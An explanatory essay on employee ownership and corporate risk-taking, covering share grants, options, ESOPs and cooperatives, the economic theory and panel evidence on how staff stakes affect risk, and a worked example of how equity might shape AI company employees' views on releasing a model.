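# Employee ownership and corporate risk-taking, and what the evidence means for AI developers

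## What employee ownership is, and which risks are in question

Employee ownership means that staff below the top executives hold a financial stake in the company they work for, with or without a vote. Scholars have studied it for about fifty years, mostly to learn whether it makes employees more committed or companies more productive. A narrower question is whether firms partly or wholly owned by their staff take more or less risk than other firms. This includes whether they plan further ahead, harm fewer people, and find out sooner about wrongdoing inside the company.

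That question now matters a good deal in artificial intelligence. Frontier AI developers are the few companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Their staff help decide whether a new model is safe to release, and many of them hold fortunes in their employer's shares. *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026) reports that when Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, listed on Nasdaq in November 2026, its staff of about 5,300 held equity worth close to $250 billion at the offer price. *AI liquidity* (Wilson, 2026) puts the total cashed out by staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI at US$14 billion.

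A safety test that delays a launch may cost such an employee money, but so may an accident that the test would have caught. Which matters more to the employee depends partly on what they own and on who pays for the accident.

### The forms of ownership

An ordinary shareholder has both cash-flow rights, which are a claim on the firm's profits and value, and control rights, which are the power to vote or decide. In *The Role of Employee Ownership, Financial Participation, and Decision-Making in Corporate Governance*, Del Sordo and Zattoni (2025) reviewed 184 studies and sorted employee plans by how much of each right they give to staff. A profit-sharing bonus gives staff only cash-flow rights, while a seat for workers on a German supervisory board gives them only control rights. The full range runs from the conventional company, whose staff have neither right, to the worker cooperative, whose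 members have both.

In the simplest case, a share grant, the company gives an employee shares or a promise of shares, and the employee then gains and loses with the price like any other shareholder. A stock option is the right to buy a share later at a price fixed now, and it differs from a share grant when the price falls. Suppose an engineer has an option to buy at $10. If the share rises to $30, the engineer can buy at $10, sell at $30 and keep $20. If the share falls to $4, the engineer does not buy, and the option is worth nothing but the engineer has lost no money. A colleague who was given a share when it was worth $10 has lost $6.

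Both kinds of award usually vest, meaning that the employee comes to own them in stages. On a typical schedule for options, according to the law firm White & Case, a quarter vest after one year and the rest vest monthly or quarterly over the next three. An employee who leaves commonly has three months to use vested options before they lapse. Staff at a listed company can sell vested shares on the exchange, but those at a private company generally need its consent and may have to wait for a tender offer, an organised sale in which they can sell some of their shares. Companies often limit grants and options to part of the workforce, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Employee Ownership Initiative*. When most staff receive them, they are usually called broad-based equity.

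The employee stock ownership plan, or ESOP, is in the United States a trust that holds company shares for staff. Blasi and Kruse (2025), in *Employee Ownership and ESOPs*, describe how one typically begins. An owner wants to retire, and the company sets up an ESOP, which buys the owner's shares on credit. The company repays the loan out of its earnings over several years, and with each repayment some shares move into accounts in the employees' names. Staff usually pay nothing, and they receive the market value of their shares when they retire or leave. If the shares do not trade on a market, the Internal Revenue Code gives the leaver the right to make the employer buy them at a fair valuation, though the employer may spread payment for a full account over as much as five years. (In China the same abbreviation means a plan through which listed firms sell or grant shares to staff, a rather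 different thing.)

An ESOP can own an entire company and still leave its staff with little say. A trustee governs the plan and must act for the exclusive benefit of the participants, according to *Who controls an ESOP?* by the National Center for Employee Ownership (NCEO), a US membership and research organisation. In listed companies, participants direct the votes of the shares in their accounts on every matter. In private companies, the law requires this only for a few events, such as a merger, a liquidation or the sale of substantially all the assets, and not for choosing directors or deciding what the company makes. NCEO's *What voting rights do ESOP participants have?* reports that most private ESOP companies never face any of the events that require a vote, except the sale of assets, and that staff who have voted on takeover offers have nearly always voted yes.

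In a worker cooperative, the workers control the firm, usually with one vote per member regardless of how much each has invested. New members buy a membership share and then receive part of the surplus. There is no market for these shares, so members who leave cannot sell them to the highest bidder. In a partnership, a form common in law and accounting and once common in investment banking, only the partners run the firm and divide the profits, while the rest of the staff draw salaries.

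| Form | Who has cash-flow rights | Who has control rights | Can the holder sell the stake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share grants | The employee, once the shares vest | The employee, if the shares carry votes | Yes in a listed company; in a private one, usually only with consent |
| Stock options | The employee, but only for a rise above the fixed price | Nobody, until the employee buys the shares | Usually not the option itself; the shares, as in the row above |
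| ESOP (US) | Employees, through accounts in a trust | The trustee; staff direct all votes in listed companies, a few in private ones | Generally on leaving; a private employer must buy the shares back |
| Worker cooperative | The members | The members, usually one vote each | No |
| Partnership | The partners | The partners | Usually only to the firm or to other partners |

The difference between the middle columns matters because a finding about one form of employee ownership may not apply to another. Del Sordo and Zattoni report that small stakes without real power may frustrate staff and do nothing for the company, or even harm it. Some of the studies they cover also suggest that staff ownership and control can become ineffective or harmful beyond a certain level.

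### How common it is

According to Blasi and Kruse's figures from a national survey, about 18% of US employees, some 25 million people, owned stock in their employer in 2022, and 8% held stock options. Many other countries lack such complete data. In Europe, about one in five employees of large listed companies takes part in a share plan, and staff below management own on average 1.7% of those companies, according to a 2024 survey summarised in NCEO's *New Report Details Employee Ownership in Europe*. The United Kingdom has about 2,824 employee-owned businesses with some 548,000 employee owners, according to Cuthbert (2026), *EO Sector Closes in on 3,000 Businesses*. Much of the recent growth there has come through employee ownership trusts, which hold shares on behalf of the whole staff, so individuals have no shares to sell.

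Participation figures for American ESOPs exaggerate how much of their companies employees own. NCEO's *Employee Ownership by the Numbers* (2026) lists 6,609 plans in 2023 with 11 million active participants, 8.9 million of them at listed companies. But Blasi and Kruse point out that a listed company's ESOP typically owns less than 2% of the company's shares, and on NCEO's figures only about 9% of the money in these plans is in the employer's own stock, or roughly $18,000 per active participant. The equivalent figure for private companies is about $112,000, and Blasi and Kruse estimate that ESOPs own most or all of some 3,400 private companies.

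Cooperatives are smaller still. The Democracy at Work Institute and U.S. Federation of Worker Cooperatives' *State of the Sector of Worker Cooperatives and Democratic Workplaces 2025* (2025) identified 820 such firms in the United States and its territories, with about 13,500 workers in total. The median firm had eight workers and charged $875 for a membership share. Co-op News' *Cicopa launches study of global industrial and service co-op sector* reported that the worldwide network of CICOPA, an international federation, includes an estimated 52,767 industrial and service cooperatives with over 2.1 million workers. CICOPA classes 74% of these cooperatives as worker cooperatives. Over ten years, the number of US worker cooperatives more than doubled while the number of ESOP participants rose by 8%, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *US Department of Labor report to Congress shows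 continued growth*.

Listed companies publish the accounts and share prices that researchers need to study risk, but in most of them employees own only a small share. The companies that employees control tend to be small and private, and publish little. A frontier AI developer doesn't closely resemble either kind, because its employees own far more than a small share and it is much larger than a typical cooperative.

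### Four meanings of risk

Risk in this research most often means firm risk, which is how much a firm's own results vary. For a listed company, researchers usually measure it by share-price volatility, the standard deviation of the share's daily or monthly returns, which shows how widely those returns scatter around their average. They can do something similar with profits. For example, if one company earns 5%, 6% and 7% on its assets in three successive years, and another loses 6%, then earns 6%, then earns 18%, both average 6%, but the second is much riskier in this sense. Some studies instead count how many firms go bankrupt or disappear.

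Risk can also mean a willingness to put money into uncertain projects. It is usually measured by spending on research and development as a share of sales or assets, sometimes alongside a count of patents. Economists often view a high figure favorably because it suggests that managers are willing to wait for a return. But the measure doesn't show what the research is for, so an AI developer that doubled its budget for safety testing could appear to take as much risk as one that doubled its budget for training larger models.

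Danger to workers is a separate risk. Its standard measure is the injury rate, often the number of recorded injuries and illnesses per 100 full-time workers in a year. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration, the US workplace safety regulator, collects yearly reports from nearly 250,000 establishments, and Blasi and Kruse describe these reports as a source for comparing ESOP firms with others. Employers file the reports themselves, so a low rate may reflect safe work or poor record-keeping.

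The last risk is external harm, which is damage to people outside the firm that the firm does not fully pay for, such as a poisoned river. Prices and accounts don't record this harm directly, so researchers use misconduct cases instead: fines, lawsuits, enforcement actions by regulators, and corrections to false accounts. These are poor substitutes, partly because false accounts mostly hurt investors, who are parties to the business. Misconduct also enters the data only when somebody catches it, so if employee owners report wrongdoing more readily, their firm may show more cases than a firm where everyone keeps quiet.

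Firm risk and external harm need not go together. A factory that dumps its waste in a river may earn steady profits for years. A small biotechnology firm with one unproven drug may have a very volatile share price and endanger nobody. So a study showing that staff ownership makes a company's share price less volatile does not establish that people outside the company are safer.

Most research on employee ownership and risk measures firm risk or investment in uncertain projects, for which data from listed companies are readily available. AI safety is mainly about external harm. If a model helps a criminal break into a hospital's computers, the hospital and its patients suffer, while the developer's shareholders may or may not lose money later. The older evidence is still relevant to AI because it shows how people with a stake in their employer respond to danger and reward, but applying it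 to public safety requires further argument.

### How researchers look for cause and effect

Employee ownership isn't randomly assigned, so simply comparing firms with and without it can mislead. One problem is selection, because firms that adopt a plan may have already differed from the rest. *What the Research Says*, from NCEO, which supports employee ownership, notes that ESOP companies may perform better because only companies already doing well can become ESOPs. Another problem is reverse causation. A young company with unstable prospects and little cash may pay its staff in options because it is risky, and a researcher who finds options and volatility together could wrongly conclude that the options made the company take risks.

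A matched comparison deals with part of this by comparing each firm that has a plan with similar firms that do not. In a study of Washington State summarised by NCEO, Peter Kardas and colleagues compared 102 ESOP companies with 499 others of similar size and industry, and found that the median hourly wage was 8% higher in the ESOP companies. However, researchers can match firms only on traits they can observe, and one of two firms with the same industry and headcount may have a far more cautious founder.

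Difference-in-differences compares how two groups change over time. Suppose volatility falls from 40% to 34% in firms that adopt a share plan, and from 40% to 37% in similar firms that don't. The first group's volatility fell by six points and the second's by three, so the estimated effect of the plan is a three-point reduction. This method removes the effect of any fixed difference between the groups, such as a cautious founder. It assumes that volatility would have changed by the same amount in both groups if no firm had adopted a plan, which is false if managers introduce share plans when they expect calmer years.

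In the 1980s, Corey Rosen and Michael Quarrey compared companies that had set up ESOPs with similar companies and with their own earlier record, a kind of comparison NCEO calls "the gold standard". The ESOP companies' sales grew 3.4% a year faster than that record predicted. When Rosen and Quarrey divided the companies into three groups by how far managers involved staff in decisions, only the most participative group had gained, and the least participative had declined. Shares alone do not seem to have produced the gains, which is a reason to consider employees' financial stake and their control separately. However, the study measured growth rather than risk, and staff can be involved in decisions without having votes.

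Researchers use instrumental variables when firms' own choices make it hard to isolate the effect of employee ownership. They look for an outside event, the instrument, that pushed certain firms towards employee ownership and affected the outcome in no other way. Suppose one region introduces a tax break for staff share plans. Staff ownership there rises by four percentage points more than elsewhere, and volatility falls by two points more. If the tax break affected volatility only through ownership, each extra point of ownership lowered volatility by half a point. This is a strong assumption, and researchers can rarely settle from the data whether it holds. The tax break might also have left firms with more cash, which would reduce volatility regardless of who owned the shares. Even a sound instrument gives an estimate only for firms whose ownership changed because of the event, in this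 case companies that would not have set up a share plan without the tax break.

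## What economic theory predicts

Economists have described at least five ways in which a stake in the firm could change how staff view risk. Some would make staff more careful than outside investors, while others would make them bolder or indifferent. All of them concern what employee owners would want the firm to do. Whether the firm does it depends on how much control they have, and most American employee owners have little.

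### Wages and savings in one firm

Meade (1972), in *The Theory of Labour-Managed Firms and of Profit Sharing*, asked what would happen if workers hired capital, rather than the other way round. The workers would then carry the firm's risk, which most of them are badly placed to do. An investor can spread savings over a hundred companies and lose only about 1% of them if one goes bankrupt, but a worker can't hold a hundred jobs. A worker whose savings are also in the employer's shares could lose both wages and savings in a bankruptcy, and so has good reason to want the firm to avoid big risks.

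The same reasoning helps explain why workers control so few firms. In *Ownership and Organizational Form*, Hansmann (2006) defines ownership as control rights and cash-flow rights together. He argues that it tends to go to whichever group can hold it at the lowest total cost, including the cost of bearing risk. In *Labor-Managed Firms*, Putterman (2006) points out that workers usually have less wealth than professional investors and are less willing to risk it. He adds that even if workers held most of a society's wealth, they might still prefer holding shares in many firms to owning the one they work for.

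How much caution to expect depends on the size of the stake. Blasi, Kruse and Markowitz (2010), in *Risk and Lack of Diversification under Employee Ownership and Shared Capitalism*, calculated what different stakes do to an employee's savings. (Markowitz won a Nobel prize for portfolio theory, the mathematics of spreading investments.) They start from a standard approximation, in which an investor's satisfaction with a portfolio is

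E − ½kV

Here E is the average return, V is the variance of returns (the square of their standard deviation), and k measures how much the investor dislikes risk. In their example a broad portfolio has a standard deviation of 20%, about that of the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the employer's shares alone have one of 40%. An employee who puts a fraction X of savings into the employer and the rest into the broad portfolio then has a variance of

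V = 0.04 + 0.12X²

A small stake in the employer's shares adds almost no risk, because the added variance grows with the square of the stake. Putting 10% of savings in those shares raises the standard deviation of the portfolio's returns from 20% to 20.3%, and putting in 15% raises it to 20.7%. The standard deviation reaches 26.5% with half of savings in the shares and 37% with 90%. If the employer's shares are expected to return 5 percentage points more than cash, and the rest of the portfolio 4 points more, the best stake is 8.3% of savings. Blasi and colleagues do not consider a stake of 10%, or even 15%, imprudent.

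Diversification therefore gives staff a reason for caution mainly when their stake is large compared with everything else they own, and most American stakes are not. *Do Employee Share Owners Face Too Much Financial Risk?* (2022), a study by Kruse, Blasi and others, examined family finances between 2004 and 2016. According to a summary by IZA, a labour economics institute, the median holding among families with stock in an employer was 3.1% of net worth, and about one in five of these families held more than 15%. They also reported more tolerance for risk than other families. People who dislike risk may avoid such stakes, which complicates any comparison between the two groups.

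The portfolio calculation understates the danger because, as Blasi and colleagues acknowledge, it leaves out the chance of losing the job and the savings at the same time. They also asked workers who had shares, options or profit sharing the most they would pay for a 10% chance of winning $1,000, a bet worth $100 on average. Among low earners, 41% would pay no more than $1, compared with 19% of high earners. If wealth has a similar effect to earnings, an employee who is already rich may accept gambles that a colleague with the same shares and no other savings would refuse.

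### Why options are different

An option's value cannot fall below zero, so options can reward a gamble that would leave a shareholder no better off on average. Suppose a share costs $10 and an employee has an option to buy it at $10. The firm can choose a steady project that keeps the price at $10, or a gamble with an even chance of $5 or $15. A shareholder ends up with $10 on average either way. The option is worth nothing after the steady project, but after the gamble it is worth $5 half the time, or $2.50 on average. Economists call this one-sided payoff convex, and greater variation in the share price makes it more valuable.

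This suggests that options make staff bolder, and many companies have granted them to executives for that reason. The argument is strongest for someone who can sell the option freely or has plenty of other wealth. In 2004 the finance theorist Stephen Ross showed that options could make a holder who dislikes risk either more or less willing to take it, because they also make the holder's wealth more sensitive to the share price. If the share in the example has already risen to $20, the employee could make $10 by using the option. If the share then fell to $15, a shareholder would lose a quarter of the holding's value, while the employee would lose half of that $10 gain.

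Billings (2019) reports in *Can Employee Stock Options Contribute to Less Risk-Taking?* that several theorists have concluded that managers who accumulate options can become more averse to risk, though few researchers had tested this directly. The prediction differs between colleagues at the same company. A new recruit whose options let them buy shares at today's price has little to lose from a gamble. An early employee with a large paper gain on old options may have more to lose than an ordinary shareholder, and will be especially cautious if that gain is most of their wealth.

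### The horizon problem

Staff may also care about when a return arrives. In socialist Yugoslavia, workers shared in their firms' income and elected the councils that governed them, but society owned the capital. A worker who left lost any claim on what the firm earned afterwards. In 1970 Eirik Furubotn and Svetozar Pejovich argued that such workers would value an investment only for the returns they expected to receive before leaving. Economists call this the horizon problem and have applied it to any worker cooperative whose members lose their claim when they leave.

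Pejovich (1992), in *Why Has the Labor-Managed Firm Failed*, sets out the arithmetic. Members can leave a dollar of profit in the firm, or take it as pay and put it in a savings account that is theirs to keep. Suppose savings earn an interest rate i and a member expects to stay for t years. To match the savings account, the dollar left in the firm must return each year at least

i(1 + i)^t ÷ ((1 + i)^t − 1)

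At 10% interest, a member who will leave in five years needs about 26 cents a year on each dollar invested to break even, and one who will leave in ten years needs about 16 cents. An owner who could sell the claim would accept 10 cents a year from an asset that lasted forever. Members near retirement would therefore vote down investments that a conventional firm would make.

Borrowing can produce the opposite mistake. Pejovich describes a machine that costs $1 million and earns $118,326 a year for 15 years. At 10% interest, those earnings are worth $900,000 today, so a conventional firm would not buy it. But if a bank lends the full price for 20 years, the firm repays $117,460 a year. Members who will have left within 15 years gain $866 a year between them, and their successors make the last five years of payments on a machine that no longer earns anything. Pejovich lists other ways members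 can shift income from the future to the present, including skimping on maintenance and voting for pensions without setting aside money for them.

Safety spending is much like maintenance, since the cost comes now and the benefit may come years later. A member about to leave would have a financial reason to neglect it. But Pejovich also expects a "conservative bias" in the same firms, because members can't diversify a claim they can't sell. A cooperative might both avoid risky ventures and neglect those that pay off slowly, so low investment alone doesn't show which effect caused it.

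The economist Jaroslav Vanek, a supporter of worker-run firms, replied that the horizon problem comes from the rule that departing members lose everything, not from worker control. Putterman explains that a firm can reduce or remove the problem by paying departing members for their past contributions to its capital, or by letting them sell their membership. Ellerman (2018), in *On some alleged 'problems' and alleged 'solutions' in the labor-managed firm literature*, likewise treats the problem as "alleged". The dispute is partly about how to describe the firm. Jensen and Meckling (1979), in *Rights and Production Functions*, had argued that what a firm can produce depends on the property rights under which it operates, and Vanek's remedies change those rights. Data are needed to determine whether real cooperatives invest too little.

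On this argument, employees who own shares they can sell should have no horizon problem. The price a buyer pays today reflects the profits expected after the seller has gone, so even someone leaving next month loses money if the firm neglects the future. This depends on buyers being able to see the neglect. If a company cuts back on safety tests and nobody outside knows, an employee can sell at a price that doesn't reflect the danger. An employee of a private company who must wait for a tender offer may also care mostly about the price on that day.

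### Free-riding and mutual monitoring

Employee-owners may want their firm to be careful but have little financial incentive to work at it themselves. In a firm with 1,000 equal owners, an employee whose extra effort adds $1,000 to profits receives only $1 of it. Economists call this the 1/N problem, where N is the number of people who share the gain. Each owner is better off leaving the effort to the others, and no one will make it if they all reason this way.

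In large companies, stock options can look like an absurdly expensive way to motivate employees. Zabojnik (2014), in *Stock-based Compensation Plans and Employee Incentives*, cites a 2005 calculation by Paul Oyer and Scott Schaefer, who fitted a standard model to the options that companies granted to middle-level employees. If the options were meant to make people work harder, a typical firm was paying each employee many thousands of dollars to compensate for risk, in return for extra effort that the employee would value at less than $100. Oyer and Schaefer concluded that firms must grant options for other reasons, such as attracting and keeping staff.

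A stake might still change behaviour through pressure from colleagues. Kandel and Lazear (1992), in *Peer Pressure and Partnerships*, accept that free-riding would seem to cancel out the incentive in any organisation of significant size, but analyse how shame, guilt, norms and mutual monitoring could restore it. When everybody shares the profit, a lazy colleague costs everybody money, and showing disapproval takes less effort than doing that colleague's work. Putterman reports that worker-run firms, where members commonly watch one another, save money by hiring fewer supervisors. In an experiment described in *Profit Sharing and Peer Reporting*, people who shared in the profits were more willing to give management accurate information about their peers.

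Peer pressure among co-owners could support a careful culture or undermine one, depending largely on what they believe will raise the share price. They have reason to stop a colleague who fakes a test result if they expect it to lead to a costly recall, but they have the same reason to resent a colleague whose honest test delays a profitable launch.

The 1/N problem is also less severe for a warning than for everyday effort. An extra hour of work from one engineer in a company of thousands will not move the share price. But an engineer with a $10 million stake who finds a fault serious enough to halve the price, and persuades managers to fix it, may save $5 million of that stake. This gives the engineer a strong incentive to speak up, provided that the fault would have hurt the company and that managers listen.

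Zabojnik suggests that options might work for a different reason, because they reward staff for learning about the firm. An engineer who understands what customers want will do the job better and will also better judge when to use an option or sell a share. Some evidence suggests that ordinary staff do know things the market doesn't. Zabojnik cites research by Ilona Babenko and Rik Sen, who found that companies' shares did better after their employees had bought more of them through purchase plans. An investor who bought shares in the quarter of companies with the highest employee purchases, and bet against the quarter with the lowest, would have earned an abnormal return of 10% a year. This kind of knowledge can help a company find problems early, but it can also help the employee who finds one to sell first, if the rules and the market allow it.

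### Limited liability and harm to outsiders

Harm to outsiders reduces a shareholder's wealth only to the extent that the firm pays for it, for example through lawsuits, fines or lost customers. In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) examined cases where the harm exceeds what the firm can pay. He observed that an injurer with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates a liability of $100,000 exactly like one that creates a liability of $30,000, because it would lose $30,000 either way.

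Shavell's model has a simple core. Let x be the cost of taking care, p(x) the probability of an accident, which falls as care increases, and L the harm if one happens. The best level of care for society is the one that minimises

x + p(x)L

An injurer who is liable for every accident but has assets of only y, less than L, will instead minimise

x + p(x)y

Suppose an injurer who cares only about average losses has $30,000 and could cause a $100,000 accident. A precaution that costs $5,000 and removes a 10% chance of the accident prevents $10,000 of harm on average, so it is worth buying. But it saves the injurer only $3,000 on average, so the injurer goes without it. Shavell proves that injurers with few enough assets take no care at all, and that above that level care rises with assets. Injurers who can't pay for all the harm they might cause also take up dangerous activities too readily.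 An electric utility with $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could do billions of dollars of damage, because the utility can't lose more than it has.

Dari Mattiacci (2003) notes that corporate limited liability creates the same kind of threshold, and that its effect on incentives depends largely on whether a precaution makes an accident less likely or less harmful. In Shavell's model, care makes an accident less likely, so even a firm with few assets has some reason to take it. But if a precaution only reduces the harm from a thousand times the firm's assets to a hundred times, the firm goes bankrupt either way and gains nothing by paying for it. Emergency plans to contain a very large accident can be precautions of this kind.

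Employees who own shares have limited liability, like other shareholders, so they can lose no more through their shares than the shares are worth. Selling stock to employees therefore does not in itself make the firm pay for harm that exceeds its assets.

Hansmann's work suggests that a change of owner would help when the new owners are the people whom the firm's risks could harm. Early American life insurers had a reason to put customers' premiums into very risky ventures, because policyholders would bear most of the loss if the ventures failed. Mutual companies protected customers from this because the policyholders owned them, and only mutuals managed to sell whole-life policies in the United States before states began to regulate insurers' reserves in the mid-19th century. By the same logic, employees who control a firm should care about accidents that injure employees, but the logic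 doesn't extend to people who neither work there nor own any of it.

Shavell considers several remedies, all imperfect. Compulsory insurance makes a firm pay in advance for the average harm it causes, but the firm may become less careful if the insurer can't observe its precautions. Few firms short of assets will buy full cover voluntarily, because much of the premium pays for losses they would otherwise escape. The law can require a minimum level of assets or make other parties liable as well. Regulators can order precautions directly if they know which ones to order. Criminal penalties can deter people who have too little money to be deterred by lawsuits.

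### A worked example

The following example combines these mechanisms. Suppose an employee has $10 million in her company's shares and $1 million elsewhere, and the company is about to release a product. The release has a 70% chance of succeeding and raising the share price by 30%, and a 29.9% chance of a commercial setback that halves their price. It also has a 0.1% chance of causing a disaster that wipes out the company and does $100 trillion of harm to outsiders, a little less than the world produces in a year.

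On average, the release raises the value of her stake by $595,000. The chance of success adds $2.1 million, the chance of a setback subtracts $1,495,000 and the chance of a disaster subtracts $10,000. If she cares only about averages, she will favour the release, and the possibility of a disaster will barely affect her decision.

Most people are more cautious than that with nearly all of their wealth. Economists often represent this caution with logarithmic utility, under which doubling your wealth is as good as halving it is bad. With these preferences, she declines the gamble. Success would take her from $11 million to $14 million, but the setback would leave her with $6 million, and overall the gamble is as bad for her as a certain loss of about $162,000. If she had $30 million elsewhere instead of $1 million, she would accept, because the same gamble would be as good as a certain gain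 of about $419,000. She would accept with anything above about $3.3 million of outside wealth.

The answer changes again for employees who hold options instead of shares. The table adds two such employees, each with $1 million elsewhere. The recruit has options to buy $10 million of shares at today's price. The early employee has options to pay $10 million for shares now worth $20 million. For simplicity, the table counts only what the options would pay if they expired just after the outcome was known.

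| Holding | Average gain from the release | Equivalent certain gain or loss | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10m in shares, $1m elsewhere | $595,000 | Loss of $162,000 | Declines |
| $10m in shares, $30m elsewhere | $595,000 | Gain of $419,000 | Accepts |
| Recruit's options, $1m elsewhere | $2.1m | Gain of $1.6m | Accepts |
| Early employee's options, $1m elsewhere | $1.2m | Loss of $3.7m | Declines |

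The recruit accepts because the options pay $3 million after a success and nothing otherwise, and they would also pay nothing if the company did nothing. The early employee is already $10 million ahead and would lose the whole gain in the setback. Neither has a financial reason to prefer the setback to the disaster, since their options are worthless after both.

If the company is worth $100 billion, the release raises its value by $5.95 billion on average. The average harm to outsiders is $100 billion, from a 0.1% chance of $100 trillion in harm. If the chance of disaster were ten times higher, at 1%, and the chance of a setback fell to 29%, the average harm to outsiders would rise to $1 trillion, but the average gain on the first employee's shares would fall only from $595,000 to $550,000.

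If the chance of success stays at 70%, shareholders gain on average from the release until the chance of disaster reaches 12%. Once the harm to outsiders is included, the release is worthwhile only if that chance is below about 1 in 17,000. (This ignores any benefits the product might bring to outsiders, which could be large.)

The employee who declined the release was worried mostly about the setback. She would decline even if there were no chance of a disaster. If the setback would take only 10% off the share price instead of half, she would accept the release even with a 1% chance of disaster. A concentrated stake can make staff cautious about risks to the firm, and this caution will sometimes protect the public, because some dangers to the public also threaten the share price. But the stake gives staff almost no extra reason to avoid harms far larger than the firm.

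A stake does give staff a reason to protect outsiders from smaller harms, as long as courts or regulators make the company pay for them. If an accident did $5 billion of damage and the company had to pay for all of it, the first employee's shares would lose about $500,000.

The example also leaves out much of what people care about. A disaster on this scale could kill the employee or her family, which gives her a reason to prevent it whether or not she owns shares. She may worry about her reputation or prosecution. She may also think it wrong to endanger strangers, but a large stake could make it harder for her to act on that belief, because stopping a release that would probably succeed could cost her millions.

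## Panel studies of listed companies

In theory, employees who own shares will usually want their company to be careful, while employees with new options may want it to gamble. Researchers test this mainly with panel studies, which follow many listed companies over several years, treat each company in each year as one observation (a firm-year), and measure whether risk rises or falls with what employees own. Some researchers find less risk where employees have a stake and others find more, but most of the American and European results are consistent if one treats shares and options separately. The Chinese results are harder to reconcile.

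### Lower risk where staff own shares

*Non-Executive Employee Ownership and Corporate Risk* (Bova, Kolev and colleagues, 2015) provides the most direct evidence about ordinary staff. Earlier research had linked executives' shares to lower corporate risk and their options to higher risk. Bova and colleagues found that shares held by staff below the executives are also associated with lower risk. They infer that these employees have a strong incentive to reduce risk and some power to do so.

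That power may come from employees' everyday work. An engineer can choose a proven component over an untried one, and a credit manager can turn away a doubtful customer. It probably doesn't come from shareholder votes, because staff rarely hold enough shares to decide one. The negative relationship was stronger in companies that gave their executives more stock options. Perhaps staff hold back executives whose options reward them for taking risks, though such companies may just have more risk to reduce.

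Bova and colleagues tested for reverse causation in several ways and concluded that it played a limited part, but they could not rule it out. A company with steady profits may find it easier to persuade staff to hold its shares, so steady profits could lead to employee ownership rather than result from it.

Ordinary bank employees can often take large risks directly, by approving a loan or holding a trading position. Lepetit, Tran and Tran (2023) studied European banks between 2005 and 2019. They found lower risk at banks where executives owned more of the bank, and at banks where other employees did, but both relationships depended on employees' ability and incentive to take risks.

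Employee ownership may also make a company's results steadier by helping it keep its staff. In a doctoral thesis, Lin (2017) found that companies that rely on skilled workers have riskier shares, and that broad-based ownership is associated with less of the firm-specific volatility that comes from this reliance. Unvested shares give skilled workers a reason to stay, so a company might lose fewer of them and have steadier results even if none of them has become more cautious.

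Lower risk-taking seems to have drawbacks when employees hold enough votes to influence the company directly. In *When Labor Has a Voice in Corporate Governance*, Faleye, Mehrotra and Morck (2006) compared listed companies with and without an employee voting block. Those with one took fewer risks, but they also invested less in long-term assets, grew more slowly, created fewer jobs and were less productive.

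Faleye and colleagues propose that employees vote to protect the combined value of their wages and shares. Suppose an employee earns $80,000 a year and owns $20,000 of shares. A project has an even chance of raising the share price by 40% or lowering it by 20%, so it adds $2,000 to the value of her shares on average. If the project fails, the company will dismiss one employee in five, and each of them will lose a year's pay. Her chance of being dismissed is therefore one in ten, which costs her $8,000 on average. She will vote against the project even if she doesn't mind risk, although an outside shareholder would gain from it on average.

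The poor growth may have another cause. In *Broad-Based Employee Stock Ownership* (2014), E. Han Kim and Paige Ouimet studied why American companies set up ESOPs and what happened afterwards. Plans holding less than 5% of the shares tended to benefit both staff and shareholders, at least in companies of moderate size, where free-riding is less of a problem. Larger plans had little effect on average, because companies often created them to save cash by paying staff in shares, or to stop a takeover by giving votes to friendly shareholders.

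Kim and Ouimet studied pay and performance rather than risk, but their finding weakens the case against staff votes. A company that is short of cash or fighting off a bidder may well invest less and grow slowly whoever owns it. Such troubles also led some companies to give employees a large block of shares, so they could explain some of what Faleye and colleagues observed.

### More innovation where staff hold options

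Options seem to have a different effect. Chang, Fu and colleagues (2015), in *Non-executive employee stock options and corporate innovation*, found that companies that granted more options to non-executive staff were more innovative. The relationship was stronger where employees mattered more to innovation, where the company gave options to most of its staff, and where options took longer to expire. Research often fails before it succeeds, and an option with eight years left is more likely than one with a year left to give the share price time to recover from a failed experiment.

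Chang and colleagues tried to separate the incentive to raise the share price from the incentive to make it more variable. They found that the link between options and innovation came mainly from the reward for variability, and that it was weaker in companies whose staff owned more shares. This pattern, found within a single set of companies, is what one would expect if shares make people cautious and options make them bolder.

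Innovation is only an indirect measure of risk-taking, though. Employees may produce more patents because they attempt more uncertain projects, or because they work harder on fairly safe ones. A company may also have granted options because it was already innovative.

### Chinese share plans

Zhou, Han and Han (2024), in *Does employee stock ownership plan have monitoring and incentive effects?*, found that employee plans at Chinese listed companies increased risk, although one might expect them to reduce it because they involve shares. China's securities regulator had relaunched such plans in 2014 after several suspensions. Zhou and colleagues collected 38,184 firm-years from 2006 to 2022, including 2,495 in which a company had a plan, and matched each of these to a similar firm-year without one.

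Zhou and colleagues measured risk by taking each company's profit as a percentage of its assets, subtracting the industry average, and calculating how widely the result varied over five years. In the matched sample, the median on this measure was 3.1 and the mean was 5.7. Having an employee ownership plan was associated with an increase of 2.4, which is large relative to those figures. Companies with plans also spent more on research and development, carried less debt and did less of what the researchers class as overinvestment. The researchers conclude that the plans encouraged risks that were worth taking.

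Their explanation starts with managers, who may avoid good but risky projects to protect their own careers. Staff with shares have a reason to watch those managers, and Chinese plans give them more ways to do so than most American ESOPs do, including a committee that exercises their shareholder rights. Staff may also work harder, which makes more projects worth attempting. A plan can also raise money, because employees sometimes buy newly issued shares. In that case the company may take more risk because it has more money, regardless of what its staff would prefer.

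There are good reasons to doubt the size of this effect. Zhou and colleagues' instrument was the average employee shareholding among companies in the same province and year but in other industries. It gave an estimate of 16.0, nearly seven times the original 2.4 and almost three times the average level of risk in the sample. The instrument may also reflect other influences on risk. For example, a province where many companies adopt share plans may also have an unusually turbulent economy.

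The timing is unclear too. Zhou and colleagues looked for signs that risk had started rising before companies adopted their plans, and found no statistically significant increase. But their estimate for the year before adoption was already 4.4, compared with 5.6 for the year of adoption, and was too imprecise to tell apart from zero. Each estimate also covers a forward five-year window, so the figure for the year before adoption mostly reflects years when the plan was in place. For plans adopted after 2018, the window runs past the end of the data.

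The increase in risk was also larger when a plan sold shares at a deep discount, locked them up for longer or used borrowed money. A discount protects employees against losses, since someone who pays 6 yuan for a share worth 10 loses none of her own money until the price has fallen by 40%. Borrowing magnifies their losses. If staff put in 1 million yuan and borrow another million, a 25% fall in the share price costs them half of their own money, because the lender has to be repaid first. In theory, borrowing should therefore make employees more cautious, so the shape of the payoff can't fully explain the Chinese results.

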